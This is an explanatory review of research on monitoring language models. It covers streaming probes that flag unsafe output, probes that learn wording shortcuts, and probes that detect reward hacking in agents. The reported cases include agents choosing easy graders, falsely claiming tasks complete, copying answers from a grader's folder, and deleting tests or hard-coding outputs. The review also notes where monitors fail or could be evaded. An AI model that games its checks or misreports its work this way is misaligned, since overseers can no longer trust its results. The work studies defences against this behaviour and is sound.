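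A monitor that reads hidden states at every token could give an early warning during this harmless stretch, but only if the hidden states already differ between openings that lead to harm and openings that don't. Cui, Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group tested this in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). They cut responses off while they were still safe, had a model continue each one eight times, and compared a probe's score at the cut with the share of continuations that turned unsafe. Higher scores went with more unsafe continuations, but the user's request may explain much of the relationship.

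### A score at every token

SingProbe runs alongside a model as it writes. The version in the forecasting test monitors Ling-3.0-flash, an open model with 124 billion parameters. At each token, the probe joins the hidden states from a shallow, a middle and a deep layer into one vector. A small attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a linear classifier then produces ten scores. Eight classify the user's request and one estimates the risk of invented facts. The remaining score, which is used for forecasting, rates how unsafe the response is so far. The probe has 5.2 million parameters and lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5%.

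The training data label whole responses, not individual tokens. If every token of an unsafe response counted as unsafe, the probe would learn to flag harmless introductions. Cui and colleagues therefore weight each token's training error by the probe's own current estimate of the risk:

wₜ = exp(β pₜ / T) / Σⱼ exp(β pⱼ / T)

Here pₜ is the estimated risk at token t, and T controls how strongly the weights favour risky tokens. The factor β stays near 0 early in training, when the estimates are similar, and can rise to 1. If β is 1, T is 0.2 and three tokens have estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the third token gets 96% of the weight and the other two get about 2% each. The probe therefore learns mostly from the harmful passage in an unsafe response, and mostly from the tokens it wrongly rates as risky in a safe one.

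This procedure trains the probe to detect harm, not to forecast it. Training on safe responses even pushes the probe to give harmless openings a low score. If its score at a harmless opening predicts what comes next, that is a by-product of this training.

### Eight continuations from one opening

The forecasting test used 500 requests, each paired with the opening of a response. All the openings had been annotated as safe, but 350 came from unsafe responses and 150 from safe ones. Cui and colleagues gave Ling-3.0-flash each request and its opening, and recorded the probe's score at the last token. The model then wrote eight continuations, and a separate model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, classified each one as safe or unsafe. The unsafe share for an opening was the fraction of its eight continuations classified as unsafe.

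Sampling new continuations is better than relying on how the original response ended, because the probe reads Ling's hidden states and can only be expected to predict what Ling would do. Although 70% of the openings came from unsafe responses, only 12% of Ling's continuations were unsafe.

Cui and colleagues grouped the openings by score. About 2% of continuations turned unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, rising steadily to 20% in the second-highest and 43% in the highest. They describe this as a correlation but give no coefficient or forecasting error, so these shares are the main result.

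The risk in the top group was 3.6 times the average, so the score clearly helps predict what comes next. It would be less useful as an alarm, because 57% of the continuations in that group stayed safe.

Cui and colleagues argue that the probe can't simply be reacting to harmful content, because every opening was safe. The safe openings do rule out a reaction to harmful text in the response, but the hidden states also reflect the user's request. A request for a scam letter could raise both the probe's score and the chance of an unsafe continuation, even if the opening gave no sign of what would follow. The forecasting test doesn't include a baseline that scores only the request or a comparison of different openings for the same request, either of which would help show whether the probe is responding to the request or the opening.

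### Discarding the riskiest branches

A second experiment compares different texts that follow the same request. Cui and colleagues chose 16 openings for which three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe, so the outcome was uncertain. From each opening, Ling generated 24 different passages of 64 tokens, which gave 384 branches. The researchers recorded the probe's score at the end of each branch and then had Ling continue the branch eight times.

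Of all these continuations, 76% were unsafe. When the researchers discarded the half of the branches with the highest scores, the unsafe share fell to 53%, the same as when they used the actual outcomes to choose which half to discard. When they discarded the highest-scoring 90%, 22% of the remaining continuations were unsafe, compared with almost none when they used the actual outcomes. Discarding branches at random did not change the unsafe share.

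Much of the match at 50% could be detection rather than forecasting. If an average of 76% of continuations were unsafe across both halves, and 53% in the retained half, the average in the discarded half must have been 99%. That would be easy to explain if the harm had already begun within the 64 tokens. Cui and colleagues describe no check that the branches were still safe when the probe scored them.

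The starting figure of 76% is also odd, because the researchers picked openings where 38 to 63% of the continuations were unsafe. They don't explain the increase, but it may have come from requiring 24 different passages from each opening. Refusals are formulaic, so removing duplicates might have removed more refusals than harmful answers.

Pruning could be useful whether it relies on forecasting or detection, since the software can discard a branch before the user sees it. But it takes extra computation, because a system that keeps one branch in ten writes ten passages for each one it uses.

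### Alarms timed against a medical error

Neither experiment measures lead time, because the first has no alarm threshold and neither marks where the harm begins in the new continuations. Cui and colleagues do measure the timing of alarms from SingProbe-Med, a version that monitors a medical model for errors such as wrong doses, which are not necessarily policy violations. This version does learn to forecast, as one of its scores is meant to rise when a recognisable error is likely within the next 32 tokens.

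In answers that contained an error, 55% of first alarms came at or before the point where the error could be confirmed. This figure resembles De Negri's early-warning rate, except that it also counts alarms at the onset. Cui and colleagues don't report how many tokens ahead the alarms came.

Detecting harmful answers at all was harder. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the main detector flagged 52% of the harmful answers. It flagged 32% with a 5% limit and 12% with a 1% limit. Between 92% and 97% of its alarms were correct, but those figures imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If only 1% of answers were harmful, about 5% of the alarms at the 10% limit would be correct.

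An alarm from the probe changed how the model chose its next words. This fully corrected 12.6% of the answers that were erroneous without the probe and spoiled 1.8% of those that were safe without it.

The general version of SingProbe had a much lower false-alarm rate, averaging 0.01% of responses across five sets of ordinary tasks, including mathematics and programming. These tasks are easy cases because few of the responses come close to a sensitive subject.

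Cui and colleagues also built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that includes harder cases, such as refusals of harmful requests and safe continuations of openings that could have led to harm. On its 210 manually checked examples, SingProbe distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.992. The benchmark also measures AUROC over individual tokens, labeling every token before the harmful text begins as safe. A probe that correctly warned of harm 20 tokens ahead would therefore score lower. A high token-level score is evidence that a probe detects harm accurately, and may even be evidence that it does not forecast well.

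### Training a probe to look ahead

*AERIC* (2026) describes a much smaller probe that learns to forecast from the start. It reads one layer of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers and combines three linear scores:

g = f − αc + βr

The first score, f, should be high when harmful text is at most 16 tokens away. The second, c, should be high when the response is safe or supportive, so that an emotional but appropriate answer doesn't set off an alarm. The third, r, measures how far the response has moved from safe behaviour on the same kind of prompt. The constants α and β weight c and r. A running average then smooths the result, giving the newest token 30% of the weight.

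To train r, the researchers paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts and subtracted a summary of the prompt from each hidden state. The training loss for a pair is

max(0, 1 − r(unsafe) + r(safe))

If the unsafe answer scores 0.8 and the safe one 0.3, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the unsafe answer scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the probe can't reduce the loss just by recognising a harmful request. Comparing answers this way addresses the main weakness of the SingProbe forecasting test, but it added little to AERIC's performance. With Qwen, including r raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 chatbot replies that may be unsafe only in context. On 550 pieces of advice, some of them harmful, the AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.858.

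Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard model that reads the text as it appears, had AUROCs of 0.683 and 0.822 on the same two sets. AERIC did slightly better, although the confidence intervals overlap. All these figures use the score at the end of the reply, so they measure detection rather than forecasting, despite how AERIC was trained.

A second test did follow the answers as the model wrote them. The researchers gave Qwen 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and told it to answer without refusing. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the answers, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers set AERIC's threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration responses, while Qwen3Guard used its built-in verdict. All the requests were harmful, so the test didn't measure false alarms on harmless ones.

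The test doesn't measure lead time either. A monitor that fired at the first token of every answer to a harmful request would get a perfect score. Across two sets of requests and both models, AERIC's alarms would have withheld an average of between 24 and 42 tokens per answer, but that is the length of the text after the alarm, not the gap between the alarm and the first harmful word. *AERIC* also describes no labels for whether the answers turned harmful after the alarm. About nine in ten of the alarms on Qwen's HarmBench answers came within the first eight tokens, which would be excellent only if those answers later turned harmful.

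### Testing on the model's own words

Researchers often train and test probes on text that other models wrote, which may differ from what the monitored model would write. Li and colleagues at Alibaba avoided this by having ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets. Another model labelled the answers as harmful or harmless, giving 268,000 pairs of prompts and labelled answers.

Their probe, Kelp, reads one layer and keeps a running memory of the evidence. At each token it mixes the old memory with a new estimate:

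s′ = (1 − z) s + z ŝ

Here s is the old memory, ŝ is the new estimate, and z lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the new evidence is strong. Kelp then extrapolates by moving the memory slightly further in the direction it has just moved. Li and colleagues say this helps anticipate rising risk, but when the model is running, the extra step is only 1/2048 of the last change. If the memory rises from 0.4 to 0.6, extrapolation adds about 0.0001. The training also discourages very early alarms, because it labels the first ten tokens of every response as safe. Only the last ten tokens get the whole response's label.

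Li and colleagues counted a response as flagged if any token set off an alarm, and reported F1 scores. The table compares Kelp's scores on Qwen3-8B's answers with those of guards that read only text. RoBERTa is a small text classifier, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma 2 has 9 billion.

| | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.88 |
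| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these answers | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma 2, as released | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ShieldGemma 2, trained on these answers | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Kelp far outperforms the released guards, but most of its lead disappears once the guards are trained on the same kind of answers. On WildGuard, the retrained Llama Guard outperforms Kelp. Much of Kelp's advantage therefore seems to come from suitable training data rather than from hidden states themselves. However, Kelp achieves these scores with only 20 million parameters.

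Li and colleagues also tested Kelp on FineHarm, where another model wrote the responses. Kelp caught 99.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless ones.

The Kelp paper does not measure lead time, although it locates the first harmful words and could have compared the alarms with them. It shows one response in which Kelp's score stays below 0.5 during an ethical disclaimer, rises to 0.8 as the plan takes shape and passes 0.9 when the concrete steps begin. An early warning should look like this, but this is a single chosen example.

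### Forecasting from the text alone

A monitor can also learn to forecast without access to the writing model's hidden states. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, StreamGuard, that is given only the request and the response so far. For each partial response in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each. A judge rated how harmful the 16 results were, and StreamGuard was trained to predict the average rating. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing harmful. Cui and colleagues used nearly the same quantity to test SingProbe, but not as a training target.

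Kavumba and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard on 813 unsafe responses, each with its first unsafe sentence marked. StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of harmless responses chosen to share vocabulary with harmful ones.

An alarm counts as "on time" even if it comes on the last word of the unsafe sentence, when the reader would already have seen the harm. The sentence marked unsafe was the first one in 91% of the responses, so there was usually little safe text to forecast from. A comparable version of Qwen3Guard, trained to recognise when text has already become unsafe, was on time in 89.9% of cases with almost the same false-alarm rate. Forecasting may account for the other guard's lead of about three percentage points, but the two guards also differ in their underlying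 models and training data.

In principle, hidden states could add information about the particular model that is writing. StreamGuard's targets average over four models, so it estimates what a typical model would do next. But the same opening can lead to harmful text from one model and a refusal from another, and a probe might detect that difference before it appears in the text. Showing this would require testing both kinds of monitor on the same safe openings, with continuations from the model being monitored, which none of these four papers does.

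Probes that read hidden states have a clearer advantage in speed. In the latency test in *AERIC*, the probe slowed generation by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard slowed it by 79%. However, a text-only monitor also works with closed models.

### Harm or writing style?

A probe can score well on familiar data without learning to recognise harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this with probes that read the last token of a prompt in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless instructions. On new prompts from the same sets, accuracy was at least 98.8%.

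The probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, but by only 4 to 21 points on an unfamiliar harmless set. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts as harmless. A different threshold wouldn't fix all of them, because one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10% of the unfamiliar harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones from HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the familiar sets, so wording alone was enough to separate most of these prompts. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then reword the harmless versions. The table shows the probes' accuracy on prompts derived from AdvBench. The correct answer is "harmful" in the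 first column and "harmless" in the other two.

| | Original | Harmful content replaced | Replaced, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts when these kept the original phrasing, and far fewer after rewording, because they had learned a style of request. They also responded to individual words, with a false-alarm rate between 40% and 80% on harmless questions that used alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

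The hidden states may still contain information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes didn't pick up that information, perhaps because their training sets differed so obviously in style that the probes could separate them without it. The experiments tested prompts, not responses, but a streaming probe could rely on the same shortcuts.

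SingProbe's training data address some of these concerns by including harmful and harmless requests with similar vocabulary, as well as refusals of harmful requests. SingStreamBench tests whether the probe avoids flagging such refusals. These are good controls for detection, but the forecasting test has none of them, so a probe that had learned only to recognise a suspicious style of request might also produce rising unsafe shares.

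AERIC comes closest to meeting the objection about unfamiliar data, because its two main test sets come from different sources than its training data. Its AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.86 are well above chance, though well below the near-perfect scores probes often get on familiar data. But the researchers didn't compare it with a simple word-counting classifier.

Kelp's tests use the monitored model's own responses, but the training and test prompts come from the same collections. RoBERTa, a useful control for surface patterns, had F1 scores within 0.07 of Kelp's. Li and colleagues found that a Kelp probe for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when they trained it on Qwen3-14B's responses but noticeably worse when they used Llama's, so the probe depends partly on how a model family writes. None of these experiments covers deliberate evasion, in which an attacker alters the hidden states so that a probe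 misses the harm.

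## A household agent that can cheat: entropy against activations

Few experiments compare entropy with hidden states on the same steps of the same agent. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) does so in a household game modified to let the agent cheat. In its main results, entropy predicted ordinary mistakes better than a score based on hidden states did, while the hidden-state score was a fairly good predictor of cheating. If this difference held up, it would help distinguish an agent that is struggling with a task from one that is breaking the rules. But only one of the three models cheated often enough to test this properly, and part of the difference may come from differences between versions of that model.

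### A game with an easy grader

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy, the measure that stands in for success, without doing the task. The game, ALFWorld, is text-based and set in a house. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, reasons about what to do and types an action, which brings up a new description. *ProAS* (2026) gives the example of looking at a pencil under the desk lamp, for which the agent has to find a pencil, take it to the lamp and turn the lamp on. The modified game also has actions such as "choose easy grader" and "claim task complete", which can earn a proxy score even if the agent has left the pencil in a drawer.

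An agent comes close to a policy violation when it claims to have finished but can see that it hasn't, because it had the information it needed to follow its instructions. Choosing an easy grader is less clear-cut. It games the score, but if the game offers that choice, the agent breaks a rule only if someone has told it not to.

To get agents that cheat, Wilhelm and Kao used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B fine-tuned on different amounts of *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of answers that exploit the way everyday tasks are graded. For each model, the Control version was trained only on ordinary instructions and answers, the Hack version only on reward hacking, and the Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50 versions on data with 5%, 10% and 50% reward hacking.

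### What the activation score measures

The hidden-state score comes from earlier work. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, read the last four layers of each model at every token. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a list of features of which only a few are active, processes each layer. After some compression, a linear classifier turns the features into a probability p, and the score is the average over tokens and layers:

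score = (1 / (|T| |L|)) Σₜ Σₗ pₜ,ₗ

Here T is the set of tokens and L is the set of layers. The classifier learned to distinguish the Control version's hidden states from the Hack version's. Every token from the Hack version counted as a positive example, even in a harmless sentence. The score therefore measures how closely the model's state resembles that of a model trained to cheat, not whether the model is about to cheat.

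The score worked well on single answers. For the mixed versions, which were not used to train it, its classifications agreed with GPT-4o's judgments with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95. It worked less well in the game. Qwen's Control version should have scored near 0, but it averaged 0.495, higher than Mix10 at 0.283.

### Predicting blunders and exploits

At each step of the game, Wilhelm and Kao summarised the activation score and the token entropy by their average, final value and three measures of their behaviour late in the step. They also recorded the context, including the step number, the previous action's type and how much reasoning the agent was allowed. A logistic regression used these features to predict the agent's next step, so a correct alarm comes before the agent has seen the result of its current action.

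The study used two labels for the next step. The broader label, "bad action", covers 53% of the 7,322 steps from the Qwen agents. Most of these are probably mistakes rather than cheating, since even the Control version took bad actions 43% of the time and it almost never cheated. The "exploit action" label applies only to explicit cheating and covers 184 steps, or 2.5%.

The main measure is average precision, which is computed from a list of steps ranked from riskiest to safest. For each real exploit, we take the share of exploits among the steps up to and including that one, then average these shares. If the first and third of five steps are exploits, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking of a long list scores about the base rate, the overall share of exploits, so Wilhelm and Kao report the gain above it. Gains for the two labels aren't directly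 comparable, because the largest possible gain depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.53, it is 0.47.

| Next step | Signals | AUROC | Average precision | Gain | Caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activation score | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.632 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | Both, with context | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
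| Exploit | Activation score | 0.769 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activation score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.156 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Both, with context | 0.756 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The activation score was close to useless for predicting bad actions. Flagging the fifth of steps it rated riskiest caught about a fifth of them, about as many as random flagging would. Entropy's gain was five times as large, though an AUROC of 0.601 is still weak. The activation score did better on exploits, raising average precision to more than five times the base rate. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps would have caught about 125 of the 184 exploits, but also flagged about 1,340 steps that no exploit followed, or about 11 false alarms for each correct flag.

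Adding entropy to the exploit predictor raised the gain but lowered the AUROC. This can happen because average precision depends mostly on the top of the ranking, while AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of an exploit and a non-exploit. Suppose two of ten steps are exploits. If they rank second and third, the AUROC is 0.875 and the average precision is 0.58. If they rank first and sixth, the AUROC falls to 0.75 but the average precision rises to 0.67. The second ranking would suit an operator who can check only a few steps, while the first would suit one who wants to miss as little as possible. The drop in AUROC is also small. With 184 exploits, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.77 would be about 0.02 if the steps were independent, and it is probably larger because steps from the same game are not independent.

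The table has no row for entropy alone on exploits, so it doesn't directly show that the activation score predicts cheating better than entropy does. Wilhelm and Kao do give an entropy-only result for Mix10, where entropy was the best predictor of exploits, with an AUROC of 0.800 and a gain of 0.246. But that result covers five exploits at a single reasoning budget. For Mix50, the best predictor was the activation score alone, with an AUROC of 0.834 on 39 exploits. The two results favor different signals, and both are biased upward because each is the best of several settings.

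The entropy results also don't show whether models hesitate or become more fluent before they go wrong. A logistic regression can treat either high or low entropy as a sign of risk, and plots of entropy before bad actions differed in direction between versions. Mix50 had lower average entropy than Control (0.465 against 0.589) and cheated far more, which would fit the fluency hypothesis, but the Hack version had the same average entropy as Mix50 and rarely cheated.

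### Which version was playing?

The main results pool steps from all five versions of Qwen, which behaved very differently:

| | Control | Mix05 | Mix10 | Mix50 | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,786 | 609 | 609 | 609 | 2,709 |
| Bad actions | 42.7% | 39.9% | 55.5% | 77.2% | 60.4% |
| Exploits, as reported | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 45.0% | 1.9% |
| Chose the easy grader | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 1.0% |
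| Average activation score | 0.495 | 0.816 | 0.283 | 0.894 | 0.966 |

The reported exploit rates are probably double the true rates. Multiplying the bad-action rates by the number of steps gives almost exactly the 3,878 bad actions in the prediction test. The same calculation with the exploit rates gives about 368 exploits, but the test has 184, which matches the easy-grader rates. The exploit column therefore seems to count each exploit twice. If so, Mix50 cheated on 22.5% of its steps, not 45%. Halving the rates doesn't change the ranking of the versions.

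Either way, about three quarters of all the exploits came from Mix50, which supplied only a twelfth of the steps. A predictor could therefore do well just by recognising which version produced each step. Based on the figures in the table, ranking the steps by their version's exploit rate, without using any signal, would give an AUROC of about 0.90 for exploits and a gain of about 0.17, better than any of the monitors. For bad actions, the same kind of rule would have an AUROC of about 0.62 and a gain of about 0.11, slightly better than entropy.

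An operator usually runs one version of a model, so distinguishing versions doesn't help decide which step to stop. The pooled figures don't show how much of each monitor's performance came from distinguishing versions. Both monitors could plausibly do so, since the activation score was built to tell two of the versions apart and entropy was lower in both Mix50 and Hack than in Control. The refusal margin had the same problem when Park and colleagues pooled easy and hard targets.

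McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that average precision can also favour improvements in groups where positives are common. Here that group is Mix50, so a signal that ranks Mix50's steps better can raise average precision more than one that helps find the other versions' rare exploits.

Results for single versions avoid the pooling problem. Wilhelm and Kao list the best predictor of bad actions for each of the 15 versions of the three models. Entropy alone was best for six, the activation score alone for three, and a combination of the two for the other six. This favours entropy somewhat, but not decisively. Entropy also tends to track difficulty in other settings, which would explain why it does better on blunders.

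### Hidden states can predict blunders too

The activation score's poor performance on bad actions could mean that hidden states contain little information about coming mistakes, or that the classifier learned something else. Experiments with other probes support the second explanation. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail its task. On ALFWorld, with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.815.

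Ruan and colleagues also compared their probes with features an outsider could observe, such as the average log-probability of the agent's tokens and the number of error messages so far. They used each monitor to stop runs early when they seemed likely to fail, with thresholds meant to let 95% of successful runs finish. In a crafting game with the same model, the probe saved 42% of the tokens and the observable features saved 25%. Combining the two was no better than using the probe alone, so the log-probabilities added nothing useful to the hidden states.

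*Goal-Drift Probes* reports even better forecasts on ALFWorld, again with Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, and with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on two separately collected sets of runs. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 after the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly related to the step number. This check matters because failing runs might stand out by how long they last, as looping responses did.

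Predicting that a run will fail is different from predicting that the next action will be bad, so these figures can't be compared directly with Wilhelm and Kao's. They do show that hidden states can carry strong signs of a blunder when a probe is trained to detect them. The household game therefore shows a difference between entropy and one particular probe, not between entropy and hidden states in general.

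### Deliberately trained cheaters

That probe also had an unusually easy target. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes. It concluded that such training leaves artificially strong traces in the hidden states compared with ordinary, more varied training. A model that picked up reward hacking by accident might show much weaker signs. The paper recommends mixing in unrelated data to make test models more realistic, so Mix05 and Mix10 are better stand-ins for an accidental cheater than Hack, but together they produced only about 17 of the 184 exploits.

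The results for the other models are weaker. Llama never cheated in the Control, Mix50 or Hack version, even though the Hack version's average activation score was 0.751. Falcon's results were the opposite of what one would expect from the scores. Its Control version had an exploit rate of 4.3% and an average score of 0.075, while its Hack version had no exploits and an average score of 0.999. Only 23 of 3,106 Falcon steps led to an exploit, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. All three models are small, though researchers have since run reward-hacking probes on larger ones.

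Wilhelm and Kao then tried the signals on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for products, clicks on them and buys one that matches the user's request. The predictor combined the activation score and entropy. For Qwen, it predicted whether the agent would buy something at the next step with an AUROC of 0.648, and whether it would make a bad purchase with an AUROC of 0.596.

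Shopping tasks normally end in a purchase, so only the second figure, for bad purchases, matters for safety, and it may follow from the first. Half of Qwen's 60 purchases were bad. A score that predicted purchases with an AUROC of 0.648 but could not tell good ones from bad would still predict bad purchases with an AUROC of about 0.62. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the WebShop results give no evidence that the signals can distinguish bad purchases from good ones.

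Steering gives some evidence that the activation score picks up something that affects behaviour. Wilhelm and Kao shifted the agent's hidden states along the reward-hacking direction to discourage cheating. With a constant shift, the proxy score that Qwen earned without really succeeding fell by 2.0 for Mix10 and 2.2 for Mix50. Shifting only at selected moments worked less consistently. These are selected results, and they don't present steering as a general defence.

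### Why the highest score didn't mean the most cheating

Qwen's Hack version had the highest average activation score but cheated far less than Mix50. This mismatch is partly because the classifier learned to recognise the Hack version, so that version scores close to 1 almost regardless of what it is doing. An alarm triggered by high scores would have gone off through most of its games, and an exploit would rarely have followed.

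Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high score as a latent state, a readiness to cheat that leads to an exploit only in the right circumstances. The most obvious of these is opportunity, since an agent can't choose an easy grader if there isn't one, even if its training strongly inclines it to. But opportunity in this sense can't explain why Hack cheated less than Mix50, because both versions played the same modified game.

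An agent also has to notice a cheat and work out how to use it. *School of Reward Hacks* teaches tricks for written answers, and the agent had to carry them over to commands in a game. Mix50 may have stayed better at this because its training included ordinary instructions, although Wilhelm and Kao didn't test that. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence that finding the cheat matters. Its agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a planted way to find the hidden word. Three of the paper's five models used it in this setting, often only after several games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

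This habit also complicates claims of early warning. If an agent keeps cheating after its first exploit, a monitor can get most of its score from predicting the repeats. Wilhelm and Kao labeled every exploit, not only the first in each game, so their results don't show how often an alarm would have come before the first one.

If opportunity matters, context features should increase the gain for exploits, but they lowered it from 0.131 to 0.111. If the cheating actions were available throughout the game, the context would have contained little information about opportunity. A better test is to keep the model the same and remove the cheating actions.

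In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) did this with 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers in two calls. Without access to the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly. Across all the models and tasks, restricting file access, checking each step and protecting the grader cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

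The models were the same in both conditions, so this drop came from reduced opportunity rather than a weaker inclination to cheat. Thaman recorded only behaviour, so we don't know whether an activation score would have fallen too. If it had stayed the same, a threshold that suited the open environment would have raised mostly false alarms in the protected one.

Thaman also made the honest solution harder, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, while leaving the shortcuts in place. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hard task can therefore make both cheating and mistakes more likely, and a signal that rises with difficulty may rise before both.

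## Reward hacking: probes run on agents at scale

The household game used small models that researchers had trained to cheat. Much larger agents also reward hack, which for a coding agent usually means passing the tests without solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, and a signal in the models' hidden states that accompanies it. The company reports that probes for this signal catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

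Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The startup is backed by Anthropic, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it.

The hacking rates seem to be based on a broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include models recognising that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Only the copying clearly breaks a rule. If noticing the evaluation was enough to count as hacking, some of these runs were not policy violations, because a model can notice a test and still solve the problem honestly. Such high rates also make a monitor's alarms look accurate, since even random alarms are right half the time when half of all runs are positive.

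### A direction for gaming a metric

Goodfire used simple synthetic examples of code to find the signal, in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. A direction found this way might reflect some quirk of the examples, so Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly.

One of these texts describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another is about a system that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither text is code, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general, rather than the style of the synthetic examples.

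But the model was only reading about cheating when these texts activated the direction. The signal could therefore also rise when an honest agent fixes a rigged benchmark or reasons that it should not hard-code the answers. Telling these cases apart from actual cheating requires honest and cheating runs on the same subject.

### Honest and cheating runs on the same problem

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model had up to three turns to solve each programming-contest problem and received the results of the visible tests after each failed attempt. In some runs it could edit the test file as well as its own program, while in others the tests were read-only. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether the program worked.

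The prompts told the agent to make the tests print "ALL PASS" by any means necessary, so its shortcuts defeated the purpose of the task without breaking a stated rule. With read-only tests, a neutral prompt cut the share of runs with shortcuts from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" made little difference (19.5% without the phrase and 16.3% with it), although both prompts told the agent it could edit the tests.

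GPT-5.4 labelled the runs from the final files and test results. It looked for shortcuts such as deleted tests and hard-coded outputs, and counted attempts whether or not they worked. For example, a run counts as positive if the agent deletes one failing test but another still fails. A human checker, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97% of 305 runs.

The probes recognised shortcut attempts reliably only when their training labels counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. In the training runs with editable tests, only 294 of 11,003 shortcut attempts succeeded, meaning that they passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A probe trained to recognise only these successes is therefore given the other 97% of attempts as examples of acceptable behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained four kinds of probe this way, and their AUROCs for recognising attempts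 were between 0.13 and 0.65. Three of the four were below 0.5, so those probes tended to score attempts lower than acceptable behaviour. Training the same probes to recognise all attempts raised their AUROCs to between 0.96 and 0.998.

The main probe, called MultiMax, gives each token a score uᵢ based on the hidden states of two layers, then averages the eight highest scores so far:

S = (1/8) Σ uᵢ, summed over the eight highest-scoring tokens

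MultiMax is well suited to detecting shortcuts that take up only a small part of a long turn. Suppose eight of 600 tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.92, close to the −1 of a turn with no suspicious tokens, but the MultiMax score is 5. The MultiMax score also never falls as the turn continues, so an alarm stays on once the score has crossed the threshold.

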